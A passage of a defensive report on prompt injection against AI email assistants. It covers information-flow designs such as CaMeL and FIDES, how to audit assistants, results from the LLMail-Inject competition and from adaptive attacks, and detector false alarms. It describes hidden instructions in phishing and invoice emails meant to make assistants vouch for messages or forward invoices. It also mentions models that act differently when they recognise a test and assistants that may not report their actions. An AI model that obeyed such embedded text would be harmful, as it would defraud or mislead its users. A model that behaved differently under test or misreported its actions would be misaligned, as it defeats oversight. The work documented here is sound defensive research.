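Suppose only the customer and their bank are allowed to read a bank letter, and only the customer and the coat shop are allowed to read the shop's advertisement. The customer is the only one allowed to read both, so only the customer can receive a text that draws on both. If version D got the assistant to send such a text to the shop, the software would block the message without analyzing its wording. The same rule could stop leaks like ShadowLeak, as long as the developer treats opening a link as sending data.

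FIDES has a second basic rule, under which a consequential action may go ahead only if untrusted text didn't influence the decision to take it. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the acting model read an untrusted text if it has to, but the model then loses the right to take such actions. Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo with GPT-4o:

| Design | Real attacks that succeeded | Office tasks completed | Average of all four settings |
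|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 0 | 37% | 42% |
| FIDES without rules | 21 | 63.5% | 61% |
| FIDES with rules | 0 | 59% | 50% |

The rules stopped the attacks in both designs, and hiding untrusted text from the acting model recovered some of the lost tasks. The completion rates are for runs without attacks. Completion fell less on office tasks, which include email and calendar work, than on banking and Slack tasks, where the user often asks the agent to follow instructions in a document. FIDES did better with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

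Other researchers' results for CaMeL vary more. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's. *SecureClaw* (2026) presents a rival system and compares the two on AgentDojo. CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their set-up, which may explain part of its poor result.

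Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL with five models. It cut the average attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. On a separate set of industrial tasks, it reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These two had little to gain on the attack test, because attacks succeeded against them in only 1.5 and 0 per cent of cases without CaMeL. CaMeL could still help strong models, because the test used standard attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt have succeeded against every leading model.

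The same study used CaMeL without its rules about data and relied only on the fixed program. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) suggests that this can be a serious weakness. With the rules off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against the model MiMo-v2.5. CaMeL blocked every attack when the rules were on, but it completed far fewer tasks.

CaMeL also costs more to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the typical AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without a defence.

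Protection can fail when one assistant hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected several agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL. The first agent treated a stranger's text as data but included it in a request to the next agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. When the researchers passed instructions and data separately between agents, no attack in their test succeeded. A developer whose email assistant passes work to a calendar assistant needs the same separation.

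Considus uses a much simpler form of origin tracking. Its connector records where it first found each email address. If an address appeared only in the text of a message or in an attachment, the assistant can't write to it until the user adds it to a settings file that the assistant can't change. This rule covers only recipients, but a small developer can build it without redesigning the assistant.

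### False values and biased summaries still get through

All these designs control what the assistant does, but none checks whether the email is true. If version C falsely promises 40 per cent off, the reading model can enter 40 in the discount field. The number is in the right format and is correctly recorded as coming from the coat shop, but the customer still sees a false discount. The assistant therefore still needs the rules from earlier sections, such as ignoring hidden text and attributing the offer to the shop.

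A false value does more harm when it determines an action. Yu and colleagues describe a user who asks the assistant to pay a doctor. The assistant looks up the doctor's address and finds an attacker's address in its place. It then uses the right tool for the task but pays the attacker. Software should therefore take payees and similar details from a source the sender can't edit, such as the customer's saved contacts, or ask the customer to confirm them.

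A biased summary reaches the customer even more easily, because the reading model writes it and the software displays it without involving the acting model. Costa and colleagues note that an email could make the reading model produce an empty summary. They also excluded attacks that only changed a text from their count of real attacks. The zeros in their results therefore mean that no attack took over the agent's actions, and version C could succeed without changing these figures.

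*The LLMbda Calculus* found that the same two cases caused trouble for several systems of this kind. In one, a user asked the agent to pay according to a document an attacker had altered. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews that contained an attacker's text. The paper calls such cases "the semantic limit of information-flow defences". A record of origins can show who supplied a claim, but somebody still has to decide whether to believe it.

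### Do strict designs remove what people want?

People who connect an assistant to their mailbox may want it to pay bills, confirm appointments and work through to-do lists that colleagues send. Strict designs prevent the assistant from acting on other people's text, which these tasks require. Customers may prefer an agent that finishes most of its tasks but occasionally leaks data over a safe one that finishes only half.

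Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with current language models. They accept the loss of capability and recommend building agents for narrower purposes. This is persuasive for a summariser or a calendar assistant, but is unlikely to satisfy someone who wants one assistant for everything.

Kolluri and colleagues, who work on FIDES, argue that the usual comparison is unfair. Studies count a task as failed when a rule stops a strict agent, but they let the ordinary agent take every action as though a person had approved it. If both agents may ask for approval, the strict agent asks less often because its software can identify which actions are safe. With o3-mini, FIDES needed 18.8 approvals per run instead of 48.2 and completed about as many tasks. Fewer requests should also reduce confirmation fatigue, though the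 researchers didn't test this on people.

Like IntentGuard, their design lets the user mark a whole email as trusted, so ten tasks from a colleague need only one approval. A further version of the system, Prudentia, tells the model about the rules so it can plan around them. It completed 59.1 per cent of the tasks without approval, compared with 50.1 per cent for FIDES. Approving a whole email is convenient but risky, since the approval also covers any instruction the user overlooked. Before asking for approval, the software should remove everything the user can't see and then list the actions it would take.

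The argument holds only when the comparison is with an agent that asks before every consequential action. Customers who use a product that rarely asks would get more interruptions with FIDES, even if those interruptions are worthwhile. Peters-Gill and colleagues offer a different reason for optimism, which is that the penalty for using CaMeL tends to shrink as models improve, although it was still considerable with the two strongest models they tested.

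A mixture is probably best for most email assistants. Summaries need no tools, filing needs only actions the customer can undo, and calendar entries can come from a form. The assistant then needs approval or origin tracking only for the few tasks that send something out or spend money.

### What users can switch off

Settings that turn off summaries are easier to find than settings that limit actions. Considus' three settings directly let a customer keep the assistant while stopping it from sending or deleting email. Gmail's and Outlook's switches don't offer that choice, since Gmail's turns off summaries and Outlook's turns off Copilot.

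Users can also limit which accounts an assistant can reach. ChatGPT's Deep Research could read Gmail only if the user had connected the account, and users of Superhuman Go, the company's newer assistant, choose which connected services it may search. Disconnecting the mailbox while the assistant browses the web keeps it from handling private mail and strangers' web pages together. In *Claude Can Help Manage Your Email Inbox*, Egbon (2026) warns people who connect Claude to their inbox against letting it send email without approval.

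## Test whether a sender can steer the assistant

Buyers usually can't see which of these limits a product has or how well they work, but they can give the product a mailbox and record what it does. This doesn't require access to the model. If they write down the method beforehand, someone who wasn't there can judge the result.

### Two mailboxes that differ in one message

To test whether version D changes what an assistant recommends, an auditor can set up two test accounts with the same invented mail, the same settings and an empty memory. One mailbox contains version A, the coat shop's plain advertisement, and the other has version D in the same position. Any consistent difference between the assistants' answers must then come from the shop's request.

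Version A is a better comparison than a mailbox with no email from the shop. An assistant may reasonably mention a shop that has just advertised winter clothes, and the auditor wants to measure only the added effect of the request. It also helps if all the shops are fictitious, so that the results don't reflect what the model learned about real shops in training.

The auditor asks both assistants to summarise the new mail, then opens a new conversation with each and asks both the same questions. Some questions should be about clothes, and others, such as a request for a soup recipe, should be unrelated to the shop. After each run, the auditor restores both accounts, because a memory saved in one run could affect the next.

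The auditor has to choose the questions, the number of runs and the definition of success before the first run. Without that definition, anyone who reads 100 answers will find something odd in a few and may call it steering.

If the answers differ, the auditor can find which route carried the request by repeating the test with only the memory entry deleted, then only the old chat, then only the email, and finally all three. If the effect disappears only when all three are deleted, more than one route was active.

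Buyers can use published test sets instead of writing new attacks, which also lets them compare products. To test promotional wording, they can use the sentences about best sellers and expert recommendations from Buecheler and colleagues' pricing experiment, which are harmless and need no changes. Each button needs its own test, as Permiso's comparison of Copilot's buttons showed.

### Four outcomes to count separately

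Most studies report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produced the result the attacker wanted. A test of an email assistant should report at least four such rates, because a product can do well on one and badly on another.

| Outcome | What counts | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| False summary | A claim that the visible email doesn't support, or a missing condition | The summary beside the email |
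| Changed recommendation | The shop comes first more often with version D than with version A | Answers from both mailboxes |
| Memory entry | A new entry that favours the shop and that the user neither typed nor approved | The stored memories |
| Action | A tool call that the user didn't request | The log of tool calls |

For memory entries and actions, the auditor should check the stored data rather than ask the assistant, which may not report what it did. A simple program can check which shop an answer names first. A person should read the summaries, or at least a sample of them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that models used as graders can be fooled much like the models they grade, and they checked every successful attack in their study by hand.

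An assistant can also take unwanted actions when nobody is attacking it, so the mailbox with version A needs an action count too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in workplace programs, including email, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. GPT-6 Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or message, in 3.4 per cent of cases, compared with 18.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI gave the models a policy on when to ask for confirmation, the rates fell to 3.0 per cent for Astra and 8.0 per cent for Sol.

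### How many runs are enough

If an assistant resists version D in ten runs out of ten, the true success rate could still be substantial. Suppose the shop's email works with probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* runs without a success is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the result doesn't exclude at the usual one-sided 95 per cent level:

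*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten runs, this upper limit is about 26 per cent. If the email worked 26 per cent of the time, an auditor would see ten clean runs in one test out of 20. For ten successes in ten runs, the same reasoning gives *p*¹⁰ = 0.05 and a lower limit of about 74 per cent.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| 10 successes in 10 runs | A true rate above about 74% |
| 0 in 10 | A true rate below about 26% |
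| 0 in 129 | A true rate below about 2.3% |
| 0 in 300 | A true rate below about 1% |

A quick approximation for clean results is 3 divided by the number of runs.

Even a 1 per cent success rate is high for a sender with a long mailing list. At a rate of 0.1 per cent per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. At that same rate, an auditor who tried the email 300 times would have about a three-in-four chance of seeing no successes. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 per cent takes roughly 3,000 runs without a success.

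Real attempts are rarely independent, though. Forcepoint's ten near-identical runs weren't, and Anthropic's test results show the same problem on a larger scale. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time when the model worked through a graphical interface without safeguards. If attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 99 per cent after 24 tries, but the measured figure after 200 tries was 78.6 per cent. Attacks evidently succeeded quickly in some situations and almost always failed in others.

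An auditor with time for 100 runs should spread them over perhaps 20 emails and five questions. The auditor should also report the results for each email separately, because an average success rate of 5 per cent could mean that one of the 20 emails steers the assistant every time.

### LLMail-Inject

The most thorough public test of an email assistant was a prize competition held in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 people made 461,640 submissions, which contained 208,095 different texts.

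Each participant wrote an email to a simulated user, who then asked a simulated assistant for something harmless. The participant succeeded if the assistant sent a prescribed message to a prescribed address, which the user had never requested. There were four scenarios:

| Scenario | The user's request | The participant's email |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarise the two latest emails | The second of the two |
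| 2 | Summarise the ten latest emails | In the middle |
| 3 | Answer a question about a project | Included only if a search ranks it among the ten most relevant |
| 4 | Answer a question about a budget | As in scenario 3, and the assistant must also send out a figure from another email |

The organisers combined these with two models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o mini, and five defences. The first defence, spotlighting, marks the untrusted text. The next three were meant to detect attacks: Prompt Shield, a Microsoft program that classifies text; TaskTracker, which looks in a model's internal activity for signs that an email has changed the model's task; and a second language model acting as a judge. The fifth combined all four. That made 40 combinations in the first phase.

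Participants knew how the defences worked and could try as often as they liked. They couldn't see the assistant's answer, but they learned which steps had succeeded, such as getting past the detector.

Of about 371,000 submissions in the first phase, about 3,000 (less than 1 per cent) succeeded completely. Another 21,400 made the assistant send the message the attacker wanted, but a detector flagged them. The detectors therefore caught about seven in eight of the emails that would otherwise have worked.

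The share of successful submissions is a poor guide to the strength of a defence, because it includes every failed draft. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also calculated, for each combination, the share of teams that eventually beat it among those that tried. The table gives this share for GPT-4o mini in the fourth scenario. The next column shows how many submissions successful teams made before they succeeded, averaged over all scenarios. The last column shows the results of a later check, in which the researchers ran the detectors on every first-phase email that had triggered the sending tool.

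| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Submissions before first success | Attacks flagged in the later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60% | 89 | 60.4% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Not measured | Not a detector |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76.1% |
| Judge model | 32% | 506 | 99.4% |
| All together | 17% | Not measured | 99.8% (detectors only) |

A detection rate alone can mislead a buyer, as the judge's row shows. The judge flagged 99.4 per cent of the attacks, yet nearly a third of the teams got past it in the fourth scenario because they could keep trying. The average of 506 submissions leaves out teams that gave up, and the number varied enormously between teams.

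For the second phase, the organisers strengthened several defences at once and added a blocklist of earlier attacks. After that, no email beat GPT-4o mini when all the defences were on, but Abdelnabi and colleagues can't tell which change was responsible. Prompt Shield did worse on the second phase's attacks, flagging 42.5 per cent, while newer versions of TaskTracker flagged more than 99 per cent.

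GPT-4o mini was hardest to attack in the first scenario, which had only two emails in the context window. An auditor who tests an assistant on a nearly empty mailbox may therefore overestimate how well it resists attacks.

The researchers later replayed collected attacks, unchanged, on models that had not been in the competition. The attacks succeeded 58 per cent of the time against GPT-4o, 47 per cent against GPT-5 mini, 32 per cent against Meta SecAlign (a model trained to resist prompt injection) and 22.8 per cent against GPT-5. On older benchmarks for AI agents, which mostly reuse a few hundred attacks from templates, attacks had succeeded against GPT-5 at most 0.2 per cent of the time. In another test, of 500 newly generated emails, 90 worked against GPT-5.4 mini and 10 against GPT-5.2. Nobody revised the failed emails, so a persistent attacker would presumably do better.

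A buyer can test the assistant with the competition's emails, which the researchers published. About 3,000 of them triggered the tool and got past the defences. Developers have had time to train on the emails, a use the researchers suggest, so a bad score is more informative than a good one. The emails are also designed only to produce an unauthorised message, so they don't test memory entries or biased summaries.

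### Defences that passed fixed tests and then failed

In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. The competition's participants did this by hand. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions reported using far more resources to attack 12 published defences. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. For most of the 12, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

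Against Spotlighting, for example, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, but an automated search that kept revising its attempts succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, the rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. Of four programs that try to detect injections, three failed more than 90 per cent of the time and the fourth 71 per cent. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selection of the tasks, the contestants together found a successful attack every time, while the automated search did so 69 per cent of the time.

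These figures don't predict what a coat shop could achieve. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power and, in some tests, the detector's own confidence score after each attempt. They were testing whether a defence could be broken at all, regardless of the resources needed. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, and most marketers' attempts would probably be unsophisticated.

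Their results show that a good score on a fixed test doesn't mean a product is secure. A developer who trains a model on known attacks and then tests it on similar ones mostly measures how well the model has learned those attacks. Nasr and colleagues add that even when a strong adaptive test fails to break a defence, that doesn't prove the defence is robust.

The combined defences held in the second phase of LLMail-Inject, which seems to conflict with Nasr and colleagues' success in getting past several detectors, even in combination. The difference may be due to the attackers' feedback and effort, since the competition's participants had five weeks and never saw a detector's score. A sender who can open an account with the same assistant and watch its answers has more feedback than those participants had, though less than Nasr and colleagues had.

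All 12 defences depended on a model or detector responding correctly to the attacker's text, and none removed a tool. The results therefore don't carry over to a summariser that can't send mail.

A buyer who receives a success rate from a vendor should ask whether the attackers knew the defence, how many attempts they had, and whether they attacked the product or only the model inside it.

### Results for 2026 models

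Attack success rates have fallen quickly in the past year. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases. The success rate rose to 33.6 per cent with ten attempts and 63 per cent with 100. Rival models had rates as high as 92 per cent.

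More recent Gray Swan results give the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |

The Claude figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and the GPT figures come from OpenAI. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from the first months of 2026 and tested Astra with safeguards switched on. The two companies may not have used the same attacks or settings, so the improvement within each company is better evidence than the difference between the companies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, calls it the company's most robust model so far on the external benchmark for indirect injection.

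The rates also depend on the task and the safeguards. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Opus 4.8 in a web browser succeeded in 31.5 per cent of attempts without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. In coding tasks, the rates were 7.03 per cent without safeguards and 2.09 per cent with them. Because the browser rate was much higher than the coding rate without safeguards but lower with them, a buyer can't use one to estimate the other.

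Opus 5 then resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, this rules out a true success rate above about 2.3 per cent for attacks of that kind. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that prompt injection is "solved", the word used in The Decoder's headline. According to the same article, OpenAI conceded in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

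OpenAI also runs its own automated attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports success rates of 2.94 to 3.77 per cent against the three GPT-5.6 models when the attack arrived in outside content, which includes email, and about 0.05 per cent when it came directly through the chat. For Astra, the rate in outside content fell to 0.21 per cent.

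That 0.21 per cent is about one-fortieth of Astra's 8.5 per cent on Gray Swan's benchmark, partly because it is an average per attempt. Over fifteen independent attempts, it would give about a 3 per cent chance of at least one success, so the counting method explains only part of the gap. Gray Swan's attacks were probably also harder. A buyer who sees only "99.79 per cent robust" can't tell how attempts were counted or how hard the attacks were.

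None of these figures measures email summaries. OpenAI's earlier system cards included a test of "connectors", which link a model to outside services such as a mailbox. OpenAI has dropped the test because recent models score so well that it no longer distinguishes them.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that in 43 per cent of its behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. These were general audits, not injection tests, and cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour or in which direction. Matched mailboxes don't remove the problem, since a model may become suspicious only when it reads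 version D. Several months of ordinary-looking mail around the test message should at least make the test less obvious.

### Why most benchmarks miss commercial steering

Gray Swan's benchmark counts harmful actions such as data theft, destroyed files and unauthorised payments. LLMail-Inject counts emails the assistant shouldn't have sent. A model could score perfectly on both and still recommend the coat shop in January because of the request in version D.

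Researchers have a good reason to count actions: the log either contains the forbidden tool call or it doesn't, and one such call is enough to show a failure. A single recommendation isn't enough, because the assistant may have named the coat shop first for a good reason, such as the quality of its boots. Only a comparison with the other mailbox can show that the request made a difference.

The comparison also needs many more runs. Suppose the assistant names the coat shop first in 30 of 100 answers with version A and in 45 of 100 with version D. The observed difference is 15 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance between repeated tests, is:

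√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.068

The usual 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the true difference could be from about 2 to 28 points. The auditor can conclude that version D probably had an effect, but can't tell whether it was trivial or large.

A smaller effect would be easy to miss. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 35 per cent, the auditor needs roughly 1,400 independent runs with each mailbox. If 10,000 customers ask the assistant about boots, that five-point rise means 500 more of them will see the coat shop first.

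A buyer who can't do thousands of runs can start with a more sensitive test. Cherep and colleagues found that promotional lines usually had the largest effect when the products had the same price and rating. So the buyer can give the assistant emails from two shops with equivalent offers, add the request to one shop's email, and move it to the other's halfway through the runs. If the assistant shows no preference for the shop making the request, a large effect in an ordinary mailbox is unlikely. If it does, the buyer still needs to test the full mailbox to find out how much of the effect remains when the shops' prices and products differ.

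## Watch incoming mail and repair the damage

Tests show what a sender could do to an assistant, but finding out how often senders try requires examining real mail. Most of the published evidence on this comes from companies that sell protection against such attempts.

### What senders have tried

The main evidence that marketers try to steer assistants is still the links Microsoft found from 31 companies, though Microsoft didn't show how often assistants followed the instructions in them. The other published cases are criminal.

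In October 2026, the security company Barracuda described a phishing email aimed at both the reader and the reader's assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the reader got an attachment with its password in the message. In case the reader overlooked it, hidden text was meant to make the assistant present the email as genuine or urgent. The email came from a public-sector domain, so a summary that named the verified sender might have made it more convincing. Barracuda described what an assistant "could" do, but didn't show that any assistant had obeyed the hidden text or say how widespread the campaign was.

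The fake-invoice campaign reported by Sublime Security in the same month also had two targets. Trent explains that the senders posed as founders or chief executives of the companies they wrote to, typically addressing financial controllers. The visible email included a made-up conversation to persuade the controller, while a hidden instruction asked an assistant to forward the invoice within the company. If an assistant had complied, the people who pay the bills might have received the invoice under a colleague's name.

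Sublime tried the message on several models. Some did not mention the hidden text, some repeated it in the summary, and some recognised it and recommended reporting the email. Trent mentions no case of a recipient's own assistant forwarding an invoice.

Such messages seem to be rare. In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of Sublime estimated that the kind of injection that makes headlines accounts for "less than 1%", but didn't specify whether they meant of all injections or of all malicious mail. They called attacks on assistants that manage mailboxes "mostly proof of concept". Their estimate predates both October campaigns and covers only what one company's software detected.

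Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, report that "almost all" of the injections Sublime sees are meant to make AI security tools classify a malicious email as harmless, rather than to steer an email assistant. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an early example, a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025.

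Sublime Security's terminology makes its prompt injection counts easy to misread. *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* uses "indirect" only for text that misleads security software, and "direct" for text that tries to make an email assistant act. Most researchers would call both indirect. Sublime also counts hidden text with no instructions, such as a passage copied from a real newsletter, so its figures cover much more than commands to an AI.

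### A search for injections that found phishing

Microsoft's experience shows that injections are hard to count automatically. In September 2026, the company described a *signature* (a fixed pattern that software searches for) that its researchers had written to find hidden instructions in email. The signature looked for a group of invisible characters that researchers often use to demonstrate prompt injection.

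The first version kept catching harmless messages that contained the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales, because computers store these emoji using the same invisible characters it searched for. The coat shop could have set it off with a Welsh flag in its St David's Day email. After Microsoft excluded the flags, most of the remaining hits came from security products, mailbox providers, and researchers forwarding or testing such messages.

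On 9 February, daily hits jumped from about 21,000 to more than 1.3 million, and they stayed high on weekdays for roughly three months. Phishing emails about business loans made up about 96 per cent of the volume, and those Microsoft sampled contained no instructions to an AI. The senders had used the invisible characters to get past spam filters.

If Microsoft had counted every signature match as an injection, it would have reported more than a million injections a day. The signature was still useful because it led the researchers to a real fraud. But Microsoft's other protections, such as checks on the sender and links, had flagged over 99 per cent of these messages without relying on the invisible characters.

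The criminals also sent their mail through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate platform for marketing email. A provider that blocked the platform's servers would also have blocked mail from honest shops.

Invisible characters show that the software received something the reader couldn't see, but not why, and the wording doesn't always make the reason clear either. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* quotes the researcher who found text much like an AI prompt hidden in a phishing email in August 2025. He thought it was probably an injection, but wouldn't rule out "obfuscation noise or even a false flag". A provider should therefore record what it found in a message separately from its guess about what the sender wanted.

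### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if injections are rare. Suppose one message in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 99 per cent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless messages. For a million messages, the result is:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

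Only 99 of about 1,099 alerts are right, or 9 per cent. In general, if *p* is the share of messages with an injection, *d* the share of injections that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless messages that it flags:

share of alerts that are right = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If the detector caught all 100 injections, the share of alerts that are right would rise only from 9.0 to 9.1 per cent. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would raise it to about 50 per cent. These figures assume that one email in 10,000 contains an injection, since nobody seems to have published the real rate for ordinary mailboxes. If injections are rarer, an even smaller share of alerts will be right.

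Tests of real detectors show the same pattern. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), 89 per cent of one detector's alerts were correct when a tenth of the texts contained an injection. If one text in 1,000 contained an injection, 7 per cent of its alerts would be correct.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers software that watches an agent's actions instead of its mail. One detector had an 88 per cent chance of scoring a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, a respectable result on a common measure of quality. Yet when 2 per cent of cases were attacks, it produced about 12 false alerts for every correct one. When 0.1 per cent were attacks, only one alert in 250 was correct.

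The result also depended on how difficult the harmless cases were. The detector wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the ordinary ones but 39 per cent of those chosen to be difficult. In a mailbox, the difficult cases might include a colleague's to-do list or a newsletter about prompt injection.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measures how many injections a detector catches when it may flag only 1 per cent of harmless texts. That limit is sensible for comparing detectors but much too loose for email. If one message in 10,000 contained an injection, a detector that caught every injection and flagged 1 per cent of harmless mail would be right in about 1 per cent of its alerts.

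Developers can reduce false alarms by training a detector on harmless text that resembles an attack. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 65.2 per cent of such texts. After the researchers added similar examples to its training, it flagged 0.6 per cent, and its performance on one set of real attacks fell only slightly. The new training examples came from the same collection as the test, so the improvement may be smaller on mail unlike that collection.

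Long emails are a further problem, because some detectors divide a text into short overlapping pieces and flag the whole text if any piece looks suspicious. If each piece has a false-alarm rate *q* and the text has *N* pieces, the rate for the whole text is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document split into 402 overlapping pieces. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per piece becomes 98 per cent for the whole document. The formula assumes the pieces are independent, but they overlap, so the real figure is probably lower. A developer still has to adjust the threshold for length, or the detector will flag long newsletters far more often than short fraudulent messages.

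### Block, label or withhold the summary

About 9 per cent of alerts are right, so an alert is poor evidence for calling the sender a criminal. But a flagged message is about 900 times as likely as an average one to contain an injection, which justifies a response that does little harm if the alert is wrong.

| Response | What happens to the message | Cost of a false alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
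| Block | It goes to quarantine | The customer misses a real email | Nobody may check the quarantine in time |
| Label | It arrives with a warning or score | A needless warning | Somebody has to act on the label |
| Withhold | It arrives, but the assistant can't use it | A missing summary | Fraud in the visible text still reaches the reader |

**Blocking** stops the message before the reader or the assistant sees it. Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026), a notice to administrators, announced this feature for companies with the more expensive versions of its email protection. The software treats a message with a detected injection as high-confidence phishing and quarantines it. Microsoft turned the feature on by default in a preview in July and scheduled the general release for early September. Administrators can report false alarms and make exceptions.

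The notice covers attacks that aim to steal information, discover an assistant's tools or expose its standing instructions. Version D is written to do none of these things, so it may well get through. That wouldn't necessarily be a mistake, because quarantining the coat shop's email as phishing would also block an offer the customer had signed up for.

Blocking has gaps inside a company too. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) points out that Copilot can also read shared mailboxes the user has access to, such as one for customer enquiries. The article recommends buying the protection for any shared mailbox that receives outside mail.

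**Labelling** leaves the decision to somebody else. Mails.ai, which provides mailboxes for AI agents, gives each incoming message a score from 0 to 1 and still delivers it. Its help page, *Prompt-injection scanning on every inbound*, advises developers to treat a high score as a stop sign but "never a low one as a green light". This is good advice, so developers still need every other protection. The label should go to the software that controls the assistant, not just into the prompt, where the model may ignore it.

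**Withholding** leaves the message in the inbox but hides it from the assistant. Microsoft's *MC1301714* (2026) describes a rule that keeps all mail from outside the organisation out of Microsoft 365 Copilot's summaries and answers. The rule is off by default. Administrators have been able to try it since June, but in November Microsoft postponed its general release to June 2027.

The rule needs no detector, so it avoids false alarms, but it excludes every message from a customer or supplier. Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) found that the rule can also exclude mail from a sister company with its own Microsoft account. The article suggests applying the rule only to likely targets, such as executives.

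A provider can withhold summaries only for messages that a detector flags. For those, the inbox can show the subject and the first visible words, with a note that the assistant hasn't read the message. With the detector in the example, about one harmless message in 1,000 would lose its summary, which most customers would barely notice. Blocking the message makes more sense when other evidence, such as a forged sender or a malicious link, also points to fraud.

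None of these responses to a detector's alert helps with version C, which contains no instruction to detect.

### Repair what got through

Help Net Security's *How attackers poison AI tools and defenses* warns that an assistant may retrieve an old message for a new task. Anyone who finds an injection in a message therefore has to check what the assistant has already done and stop it from using that message again.

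| Step | What a user can do | What needs an administrator |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep the original | Save the message as a file outside the mailbox | Export it from quarantine |
| 2. Look for links that pre-fill a prompt | Check the browser history | Search the logs of mail, chat messages and clicks |
| 3. Clean the memory | Read the entries and delete suspicious ones | Tell affected users what to look for |
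| 4. Remove the message from retrieval | Delete it and empty the bin | Remove copies from other mailboxes, or exclude outside mail |
| 5. Ask the affected questions again | Repeat them in a new chat | Repeat them in a test account |
| 6. Review actions | Check sent mail, inbox rules and the calendar | Check the log of tool calls |

If the assistant can send mail or spend money, the sixth step should come directly after the first, because a bank may still be able to stop a payment.

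**The original message** has to include the code, since a screenshot leaves out whatever the sender hid. Forwarding can change the code, and it puts another copy where an assistant may read it. O365Reports notes that Microsoft permanently deletes quarantined messages after 15 days unless the organisation has chosen a different period. An administrator can later replay the original in an isolated test mailbox to check whether a fix works.

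**The log search** looks for links like those behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons. Microsoft published ready-made searches for email, Teams messages and records of clicked links. They look for web addresses of AI assistants that also contain words such as "remember", "trusted" or "future". The click search works only if the company uses Microsoft's link protection. The search words are all English, so a company in Lyon should add French ones.

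These searches go back 30 days at most, while a memory entry can last for years. If an employee clicked such a link in November and gets an odd recommendation in January, the click may no longer be in the log. Microsoft also suggests searching the company's web traffic logs and browser history, which may go back further. A recorded click shows only that somebody opened the link, so that person has to check the assistant's memory to find out whether it saved anything.

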